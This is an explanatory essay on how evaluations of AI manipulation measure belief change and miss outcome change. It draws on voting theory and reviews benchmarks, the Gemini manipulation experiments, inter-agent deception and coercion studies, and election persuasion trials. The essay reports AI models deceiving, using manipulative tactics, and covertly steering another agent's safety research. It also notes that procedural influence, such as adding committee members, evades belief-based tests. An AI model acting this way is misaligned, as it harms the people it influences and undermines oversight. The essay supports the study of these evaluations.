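# Separating belief change from outcome change when evaluating manipulation by AI systems

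## What is the difference between changing minds and changing outcomes?

An AI system can influence a group's decision either by changing what people think about the question or by changing how their views are turned into a decision, which includes who votes, which options they vote on, and how their votes are combined. Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation (roughly, influence that bypasses a person's reasoning) mostly look for changes in belief, for example by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation with a chatbot. A system that changed the group's decision without changing anyone's beliefs would pass such a test. Political scientists and voting theorists drew this distinction long before anyone ran these tests, partly using terms that AI researchers now use for other things.

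A committee of five is choosing between A and B by simple majority. Three members favour A and two favour B, so A would win. Someone who wants B could persuade one A supporter to switch, making the vote 3 to 2 for B. They could instead add two members who already favour B, making it 4 to 3, or only one if the rules settle ties in favour of B. Each method changes the outcome, but only persuasion changes what any member thinks.

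A before-and-after poll of the committee could easily mislead. Support for B rises from 40 percent to 57 percent when the two newcomers arrive, which looks like persuasion to anyone who compares averages without following individuals.

### Two inputs, one outcome

The committee's decision depends on two things, so one can write it as a function of two inputs:

O = F(V, P)

V is the list of views held by everyone who might take part. P is everything that turns those views into a decision: who takes part, which options they may choose from, in what order, and how the votes or comments count. O is the outcome. V has to include the views of people outside the room, because otherwise adding the two newcomers would count as a change in opinion. Their views were already in V, and adding them changed who takes part, which belongs to P.

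An outcome change is a difference between what the group decides and what it would have decided without the influence. The change comes by the belief route if different views lead to a different decision under the same procedure, so that F(V′, P) differs from F(V, P). It comes by the procedure route if a different procedure leads to a different decision from the same views, so that F(V, P′) differs from F(V, P). Often both the views and the procedure change, and dividing the effect between them requires a separate method.

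The idea is old in the study of institutions. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) traces it to the economist Charles Plott, who wrote it as "Preferences x Institutions => Outcomes", where institutions are the rules of the game. In its example, five friends in a car are choosing a restaurant. Two want seafood, one wants ribs, one wants Tex-Mex, and the driver is vegan. Under plurality rule, they eat seafood. If the choice needs a majority, they can't decide until somebody gives way. If the driver decides, they eat vegan food. Persuading one more passenger to want seafood would settle the choice under majority rule but change nothing under the other two rules, so the effect of persuasion depends on the procedure.

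Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, make the distinction more exact by writing a group's choice as C(X, x₀, D(R₁, …, Rₙ)). X is the set of available options, and x₀ is the status quo, which stands if nothing else wins. R₁ to Rₙ are the members' preferences, and D represents the rules that determine which coalitions can impose one option over another. Only the Rs describe what people want, and the rest describes the procedure. In their experiments, a designer could steer a group of ten by arranging its subcommittees, without changing anyone's preferences, and the participants were satisfied that the process was fair.

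AI systems can also change outcomes without changing minds. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), experimenters held group members' preferences (V) fixed and let three language models choose how to combine them (P). The models reached different group choices from the same preferences because they combined them differently. When the experimenters told them which rule to apply, the models picked the right winner in all 1,500 trials, so the differences did not come from misunderstanding the rules.

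Belief change means a change in what a person believes or prefers about the matter up for decision. If somebody persuades the committee that it should have seven members, the committee members have changed their minds about the procedure but not about A or B. This is still the procedure route, even though it happened through talk alone.

### From belief to ballot

"Views" is a loose word, and there are several steps between a person's thoughts and the group's decision. Thinking that B is cheaper is a belief, while wanting B is a preference, and two people with the same beliefs can have different preferences. The ballot is what the member submits, which need not match the preference. The outcome is what the group decides. Belief change covers both beliefs and preferences. Any of the four can change while the others stay the same.

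| What happens to the committee | Views on A and B | Ballots of the original five | Rules and membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker convinces one A supporter | One changes | One changes | Same | B, 3 to 2 |
| Somebody pays one A supporter to vote for B | Same | One changes | Same | B, 3 to 2 |
| Two B supporters join | Same | Same | Changed | B, 4 to 3 |
| One A supporter hears that the others all want B, and goes along | Same | One changes | Same | B, 3 to 2 |

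The paid vote fits the model badly because the member still prefers A and the formal rules have not changed. The payment counts as part of the procedure if the procedure includes everything between views and decision, but that is mostly a matter of classification. An evaluator who records both ballots and views does not need to rely on it.

The rumour in the last row is harder. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people think or want, such as how popular a proposal is. The member who goes along still thinks A is the better choice and has only revised a belief of this kind about the other four. People can have many reasons to act on such a belief, such as disliking being the odd one out or preferring to gain some goodwill by giving up a lost cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a similar example, in which one person convinces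 another that a choice will bring disapproval or even rejection from friends. The manipulator may also exaggerate how strongly the friends disapprove.

It is unclear whether this counts as changing minds. Something in the member's mind did change, which suggests the belief route, but a questionnaire about the merits of A and B would not detect it, just as it would detect nothing with the two newcomers. Second-order beliefs also turn into ordinary ones, because people take popularity as a sign of quality. *Steering the Herd* (2025) considers this kind of spread, with an AI recommender that suggests a restaurant to one customer after another while people also observe and learn from each other. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes AI agents that join comment threads, often indistinguishable from human users, while an operator sets their number, timing and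 stance. Such agents might win readers over with arguments, or they might just make an opinion look common. The two-input model doesn't have a clear place for the second effect, so the best an evaluator can do is measure second-order beliefs separately and say which route they have been counted under.

### Riker: rhetoric and heresthetic

In the early 1980s, the political scientist William Riker coined "heresthetic", the best-known name for changing outcomes through procedure. *William Harrison Riker* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, 2001) describes it as manipulating the structure of issues for political advantage. Riker contrasted heresthetic with rhetoric, which works by persuasion. *Comment* (Tulis, 1991) quotes him as saying that in heresthetic "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all". Herestheticians leave people's preferences as they are and arrange the choice so that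 those preferences produce the outcome they want.

This works because majorities are often less definite than they look. With three or more options, a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by majority vote, even though every member's own preferences are consistent. No option then beats all the others, so the winner depends on which votes the group takes and when it stops. Riker thought this was normal whenever people judge a question by several standards at once.

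Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, tested the idea on the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 and its long argument over how to choose a president. The early favourite was election by the national legislature. Its opponents wanted the executive to be independent of the legislature, and kept proposing electors instead. In July the legislature won. Then, on 24 August, John Rutledge of South Carolina moved that the two houses should vote together in a joint ballot, which would have favoured the large states. The motion passed 7 to 4, and there were now three options in play:

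- Legislative election without a joint ballot had beaten electors in July.
- Legislative election with a joint ballot beat the version without one.
- Electors tied with the joint-ballot version, 4 to 4, with two states divided.

Riker calls this a cycle, although it includes a tie and so is not a complete one. The delegates saw a deadlock and later referred the question to a committee made up mostly of opponents of legislative election and their allies. That committee invented the electoral college, and the Convention approved its report 9 to 2. Riker thinks legislative election would probably have survived if Rutledge had not raised the joint ballot.

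That last claim is a guess about how the Convention would otherwise have gone, and the case does not fit the definition perfectly. Riker credits the winners with rhetorical as well as heresthetical skill, since they argued all summer for the separation of powers and some delegates, including Madison, came over to their side. Both routes can also contribute to a single vote. Between 24 and 26 July, Virginia's delegation swung towards legislative election. Riker reconstructs its earlier position as 4 to 2 against, and attributes the swing to James McClurg going home and John Blair changing sides. Both changes were needed, because McClurg's departure alone would have left a 3 to 2 majority against, and Blair's switch alone would have produced a tie. The records do not show whether Blair changed his mind or only his vote.

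Another debate in political science, about power, had already covered some of the same ground. Robert Dahl measured power by looking at who got their way in open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power when they keep an awkward issue off the agenda, so that no open dispute arises. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added that people can exercise power by shaping what others want, which can leave those others with no grievance to raise. Very roughly, Bachrach and Baratz described the procedure route and Lukes the belief route, although Bachrach and Baratz also counted reinforcing convenient public values as a way to keep an issue off the agenda. Lukes's critics asked how anybody could know what people would have wanted otherwise. The procedure route has a similar problem, because showing that a changed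 agenda changed the decision requires saying what agenda the group would have had instead.

### Bribery, manipulation and control in voting theory

Computer scientists who study elections divide the ground differently. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, name three main kinds of attack that the field studies:

- **Manipulation** is strategic voting: a voter reports preferences other than the true ones to get a better result.
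- **Bribery** is an outsider choosing certain voters and getting them to vote as the outsider wishes.
- **Control** is changing the structure of the election by adding, removing or dividing up voters or candidates.

Control changes outcomes almost purely through procedure, and adding the two newcomers to the committee is a textbook case of "control by adding voters". *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) gives everyday examples that range from admirable to shabby. Getting one's supporters to the polls is control by adding voters, and holding the election on an inconvenient date is control by deleting them. Gerrymandering is control by partition, and entering an extra candidate to split a rival's vote is control by adding candidates. The definition of control does not separate acceptable tactics from unacceptable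 ones.

Bribery does not fit either route as neatly. The model includes whether a ballot changed and at what price, but not why. As Faliszewski and colleagues point out, the price can also represent how difficult a voter is to convince. In the model, an honest argument and a cash payment are therefore the same operation, although only the argument changes the voter's mind. Anyone who uses these categories to evaluate an AI system has to restore that distinction.

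The field's main question is how hard such attacks are to compute. In Copeland voting, an option scores a point for each head-to-head majority win and half a point for each tie. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this system resists every standard type of control aimed at making a chosen candidate win, meaning that working out whether such an attack can succeed is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. They were thinking partly of automated settings, where software agents might hold hundreds of elections a minute and nobody could check each one for tampering. The hardness result covers only the worst cases, however, and Erdélyi and colleagues note that shortcut methods often do well on hard election problems. When a committee of five chooses among three options, anyone can try all the arrangements.

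### The same words in AI research

In AI research, "control" can mean changing beliefs rather than outcomes. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* uses "programmable collective belief control" to mean designing interventions that shift what a population believes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), "utility control" means rewriting a model's own preferences, for instance to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which involves no election and no change in any voter's beliefs.

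The meaning of "manipulation" has also changed. In voting theory, a manipulator is a voter who misreports a preference, which need not affect anyone else's thinking. AI researchers usually mean something that a model does to a person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of models that know a user's values, biases and weak spots, tailor their appeals to them, and over time change what the user wants. In this literature, persuasion is any influence aimed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning.

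Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the candidates into three families: manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, for instance, then nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, because their targets almost always notice them. In all three families, the manipulator works on the target's thinking or motives. Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts how the person decides. Yet much of Riker's 1986 book on heresthetic, *The Art of Political Manipulation*, is about interfering with options. By Raz's definition, adding the two newcomers to the committee did not manipulate any of the original five members.

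## What do today's tests of AI manipulation measure?

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation record the tactics in a model's text, a change in a person's beliefs, or an action the person takes afterwards. A few record all three. In nearly every test, a model talks to one person, or to another model playing a person, and can use only words. It cannot add members to a committee or reorder an agenda, so its score is little evidence of what it would do with that kind of access.

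Consider again the committee of five that is about to choose A over B by 3 to 2, and suppose somebody has told an AI assistant to get B chosen. The table lists four things the assistant might do and shows whether an evaluator would notice each one by reading the assistant's messages, asking the original five members about A and B, or looking at how those five vote.

| What the assistant does | Visible in its messages | Visible in the five members' views | Visible in the five members' votes |
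|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates a danger and frightens one A supporter into preferring B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convinces one A supporter with accurate evidence | No tactic to find | Yes | Yes |
| Tells one A supporter, falsely, that the other four want B, and the member goes along | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adds two B supporters to the membership list | No | No | No |

Accurate evidence and scare stories both change people's views and votes, so an evaluator who records only beliefs or actions cannot tell manipulation from good advice. To detect that members had been added, the evaluator would have to check the membership list and the committee's decision.

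### Tactics in the text

The cheapest tests need no human participants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for tricks that steer users against their own intentions. It uses 660 prompts meant to provoke such behaviour, in six categories that include favouring the developer's own products and posing as the user's friend. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three of those models also judged the replies. On average, 48 percent of replies contained the dark pattern being tested, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30 to 61 percent. Newer models have replaced all 14, and because the prompts were adversarial, the rates don't estimate how often users meet these patterns in ordinary use.

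One of the six categories, "sneaking", comes close to the procedure route. It means changing the meaning of a text when the user has asked only for a summary or a rephrasing, and it was the most common pattern, at 79 percent. An assistant that summarises members' comments for a committee chair could influence a decision this way without changing what any member thinks. The benchmark contains no committee or decision, so it can't measure the consequences of the distorted summaries it counts.

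*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations rather than single replies. Its 1,000 scenarios covered topics such as shopping, life planning and contested social issues. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also judged each conversation, scoring it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, such as fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail. The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its replies. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. Two tactics, flatly denying facts and doubling down on a falsehood, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations.

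Yue and colleagues also rated how well the simulated user kept its independence. These ratings fell as the manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weaker evidence that manipulative text works than the correlation suggests, because each of the 65 data points is an average over 200 conversations, which hides most of the variation between individual cases. The simulated user was also a language model, and Yue and colleagues accept that it may lack the irrationality and resistance of real people.

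### Changes of belief

The link between tactics and belief change nearly disappears with real people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduces PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful (selling something, or making the user dependent on it) or benign. Beliefs moved by 3.3 points on average, with a median near zero and a standard deviation of about 22 points.

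Shen and colleagues then ran the prompts from four existing detection frameworks over all the conversations. Only one of the nine resulting measures, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with the size of the belief shift, and only weakly (0.137). The correlations for truthfulness, deception and specific manipulative strategies were close to zero. Language models did better when asked directly to predict a person's final rating, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. A test of tactics can therefore flag a model that hasn't changed anybody's mind and miss one that has.

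Shen and colleagues point out that what people report believing does not fully reflect what they do. Researchers nevertheless use belief shift to judge defences as well as attacks. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants' beliefs moved 3.30 points towards the model's goal when warnings about manipulative tactics appeared during the conversation, compared with 15.30 points without them.

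Other researchers measure the opinions of AI systems. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models each try to change the stance of another model that played a voter. Depending on the persuader, between 82.2 and 98.8 percent of attempts moved the voter in the intended direction. In a further experiment, called "voting manipulation", one model tried to talk another into a decision, without altering the electorate, the options or the count. Success rates ranged from 65.3 to 94.4 percent.

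The ten models rank differently on the two sets of scores. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 was the least successful at reversing attitudes and the most successful at changing votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on attitudes and came seventh on votes. The experiments may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that changing opinions and changing votes are separate skills, even when the targets are language models.

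Liu and colleagues also trained two models to hold on to their opinions, which cut their average opinion shift by 62 and 49 percent.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recorded tactics, beliefs and actions together. The team, at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, which covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They divided participants at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

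- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Given only the goal.** The model had a covert goal but no instructions about tactics. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Control.** Participants read a set of cards instead of talking to a model. The cards also favoured one side.

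Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The control group also read one-sided material, so the experiments measure how much more effect a conversation has than that material, which is less than the conversation's full effect.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects.

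Participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers converted these ratings into two yes-or-no measures, depending on where a person started. People who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as changed only if they crossed the midpoint, which was called a flipped belief. Those who started neutral or on the same side counted if they covered at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a person at 60 had to reach 80. These thresholds discard a good deal of information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 45 does not count as a change.

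Each experiment then offered two actions, one of which cost money. Policy participants could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a civic organisation. Finance participants could ask to see an adviser and stake extra bonus money on the investment split they had chosen. Health participants could also ask to see an adviser, or trade some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. Participants learned at the end that the petition, the organisation and the supplements were fictitious.

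The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio divides these odds by the control group's, so 1 means no difference. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only the goal. An asterisk marks results whose 95 percent confidence interval includes 1.

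| Measure | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Petition or request for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Money given up or staked | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

The effects were largest in finance. Among people who began by favouring the other fund, 65 percent switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 35 percent of those who read cards. People who talked to the model also staked their bonus more often, but were not detectably more likely to ask for an adviser. In health, the model told to manipulate raised the share of people whose beliefs flipped from 46 to 55 percent, but had no detectable effect on either action.

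Beliefs therefore changed in several cases where behaviour did not, but some of these gaps may come from weak measurement. Fewer than 15 percent of policy participants donated in any group, so the confidence intervals for donations are wide. When the model was given only the goal, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both donations and petitions. Only the petition result was statistically significant, mainly because far more people signed than donated.

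The health results are also harder to interpret because the cards were unusually effective there, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from other users, which left less room for the model to outdo them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues think may reflect its built-in caution about medical topics. Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results for one subject or country therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

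#### Tactics and success

The researchers use "propensity" to mean the frequency of manipulative tactics and "efficacy" to mean the rate at which people change. To measure propensity, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and blaming an out-group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of those from the model given only the goal.

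The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many responses as the other, yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in beliefs or actions on public policy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These correlations do not establish causation, since a model might appeal to fear because someone is resisting it. In finance and health, the model told to manipulate outperformed the other on some measures of belief, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

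The counts are also rough. The judging model was 94.8 percent accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57.3 percent accurate on a harder set labelled by ordinary raters. Efficacy includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

#### What the action measures leave out

In the policy experiments, the petition and the organisation always matched the belief the participant had just stated. Somebody who still opposed a policy after the conversation saw a petition against it. The design therefore could not show a person acting in line with the model's position while still holding the opposite opinion, like the committee member who hears the false rumour and goes along. The experiments on the other two subjects linked action to stated belief in a similar way. Finance participants, for example,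 could stake their bonus only on the split they had chosen.

The link also makes the petition result harder to interpret. The study counted signatures on petitions that agreed with the model's goal, so flipping a person's belief changed which petition they saw, and that alone could raise the count. The count would also rise if someone who already agreed with the petition needed only a push to sign it, and the odds ratios combine the two effects.

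Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They distinguish manipulation from the related practices of nudging, which they define as altering how a choice is set up, and coercion, which forcibly restricts the options. Of the kinds of influence they discuss, these two are the closest to changing a decision procedure. They also write that experiments on one person at a time only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies.

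### Actions and decisions

Other researchers put more weight on behaviour. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), which reports an experiment with 120 people, calls for safety tests to examine what users do as well as what the model writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes real donations among its measures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two large experiments with real petitions, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They found no correlation between how much different versions of a model shifted attitudes and how much they increased petition signing. Ranking models by how much they change beliefs may therefore give the wrong order for how much they change behaviour.

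The test that comes closest to recording a decision involves only AI agents. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent sought another's approval for something the second agent had grounds to reject: a proposal for handling personal data, code with a security flaw, or a research report that had to follow a registered plan. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared approval rates with those from runs without that instruction.

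Deception raised approvals by 31.2 percentage points, persuasion by 18.9 and coercion by 5.7. Part of each increase comes from the study design, because ordinary runs ended at the first decision, while agents instructed to use one of these methods could keep trying after a rejection. The methods also overlapped, since 57 percent of the "persuasion" conversations contained a false claim, which the researchers had forbidden.

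In another setting, two agents worked on the same AI safety problem and shared a forum, and one had a hidden aim of steering the other towards an unproductive line of research. The hidden aim raised the share of runs in which the target changed direction by 21.36 percentage points. The increase depended heavily on which models took part. It was more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both agents, while several other models had little or no effect. The experiment used a language model to judge how far the direction of the target's work had drifted, but did not measure what the target believed about that work.

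Because this test records decisions, it can detect influence that a questionnaire about beliefs would miss. Coercion, as Smith and colleagues define it, works by threatening and imposing bad consequences, so a target can give in while still thinking the request should fail. The first agent in the experiments had tools for imposing such consequences, but it is unclear whether they or the threats made any target give in. Nearly all approvals that followed a threat came either at the target's first reply or after the first agent had also argued its case, and no target gave the threat as its reason for approving. The targets may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have used them as an excuse to give in.

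In the approval tests, a single agent made each decision, so changing its answer also changed the outcome. The tests had no other ways to change the outcome, such as combining votes, altering a group's membership or rearranging its agenda. Smith and colleagues studied only pairs of agents, and they note that their results do not cover influence that builds up or spreads among many agents.

### Legal and company definitions

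The tests follow the definitions of manipulation fairly closely. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They write that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. In this sense, an outcome is harm to someone's interests, so the result of a vote does not necessarily count as one.

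Kran and colleagues describe the Act as prohibiting techniques that persuade users into unwanted behaviour, or that deceive them into decisions and impair their free choice. Both kinds of technique act on how a person decides, so the prohibition would not obviously cover adding two members to a committee.

Annex III of the Act comes closer to the procedure route. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. But this category imposes duties on providers and users rather than defining manipulation, and it excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

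Google DeepMind's safety framework uses "critical capability levels" to mark abilities that could make a model dangerous. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company has added an exploratory level for models that people could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors in direct human-AI interactions" in ways that could lead to severe harm. This definition covers behaviour as well as belief, so an assistant that talked a committee chair into adding two members might meet it if the harm were severe enough. An assistant that maintained the membership list and added the two members itself would not, because it would have changed the decision without interacting with anybody.

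Shanghai AI Laboratory's report uses a narrower definition. Liu and colleagues define persuasion and manipulation as causing significant shifts in human or model opinions through dialogue, especially by hidden or unfair means, and they treat such a shift as the sign of success. By that standard, an assistant that secured B by changing the membership list would have failed to manipulate the committee, because the original five members would still prefer A by 3 to 2.

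## When does a change of belief change the outcome?

A change of belief changes an election result only if enough voters adopt the new view, still hold it on polling day and vote by it, and the race is close enough for their votes to matter. Trials of AI persuasion mostly measure how far opinions move straight after a conversation. Even a large shift at that point can have almost no effect on the result.

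Suppose a million people vote, and A leads B by 520,000 to 480,000, or four percentage points. A chatbot that argues for B talks to 20 percent of the voters. Among those 200,000 people, a net 3 percent (6,000) switch from A to B, and half of them switch back before polling day. The remaining 3,000 raise B's share of the vote by 0.3 points. A loses the same 3,000 votes, so the margin narrows by 0.6 points, and A still wins by 517,000 to 483,000. If A had started with a lead of 502,000 to 498,000, the same 3,000 people would have given B the election by 501,000 to 499,000.

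The general form is:

change in margin = 2 × shift × reach × persistence × action

"Action" is the share of people with a lasting new preference who vote according to it, and the example sets it at 1. With the same reach and persistence, the chatbot would have to produce an immediate shift of more than 20 points to overturn the four-point lead.

The 2 in the formula applies only to people who switch sides, since an A supporter who stays at home changes the margin by one vote. The formula also treats the steps as independent, although the people who are easiest to reach may be the hardest to influence. The example also leaves out any use of chatbots to argue for A.

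### Four large trials

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a model persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments they ran around elections in three countries. Vargiu and Nai discussed both studies in the same journal, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* added real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday use.

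| Trial | People persuaded or studied | What it measured | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* | 76,977 | Attitude | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale |
| Lin and colleagues, *Nature* | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Attitude and voting intention | 1.5 to 3.9 points among opponents in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 6,923 | Attitude in three studies, action in a fourth | About 13 points on attitude, 21 pence of a £1 bonus donated |
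| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | Attitude, including a hypothetical ballot question | 1 point from covert persuasion, 21 from one open conversation |

None of the four measured a collective result, such as who won an election or what a committee decided.

### How large is the shift?

In the *Science* trial, British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The statements covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The 9.4-point average includes people who already agreed with the model, and the average among those who initially disagreed was 15.2 points.

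Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

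Lin and colleagues found smaller effects in a presidential race. Two months before the 2024 American election, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The team also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, for which Vargiu and Nai report double-digit effects.

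David Rand, a senior author of the study, said these effects could sway a significant proportion of voting decisions, as The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported. But a one-point shift on an attitude scale does not necessarily shift the vote by one percentage point. A person who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 still opposes the candidate, while one who moves from 48 to 52 has changed sides. The number of votes that change therefore depends on how many people start near the middle.

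A modest movement on the scale can also produce a larger movement in votes. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12 percent of its length, but moved support on a hypothetical ballot question by 21 percentage points. Neutral answers to the ballot question were counted as votes against, so a small move from neutral to mild support added a vote in favour.

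### How many people does it reach?

Nearly all this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most trials guarantee that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it.

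Velez and colleagues measured changes in both belief and outcome. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject at the end.

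The researchers chose basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money and few people hold firm views on it. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention, and the assistant had raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

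Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The matching estimate on the ballot question was 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The result is therefore consistent with both no effect on votes and a three-point shift.

Low reach explains only part of the gap between the two methods. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never encountered the argument, the covert effect rose to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. In the covert conversations, the assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income, compared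 with 212 in the open one. Many people may therefore have received the message without much argument for it.

Timing may also have widened the gap. Participants answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, but by then a covert remark could be weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark within the previous day, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, which is closer to the open conversation's effect but still less than a third of it. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's choice of topics determined whether they were in this group.

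### How long does it last?

In the *Science* trial, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same time. The worked example assumes that half the shift lasts, so it somewhat overstates the lasting effect of a chatbot that talks to voters a month before an election.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which recontacted participants five to ten months after their conversations. Of these, 2,782 rated their attitudes again. The effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI systems kept their advantage over people, but it had shrunk to 1.5 points.

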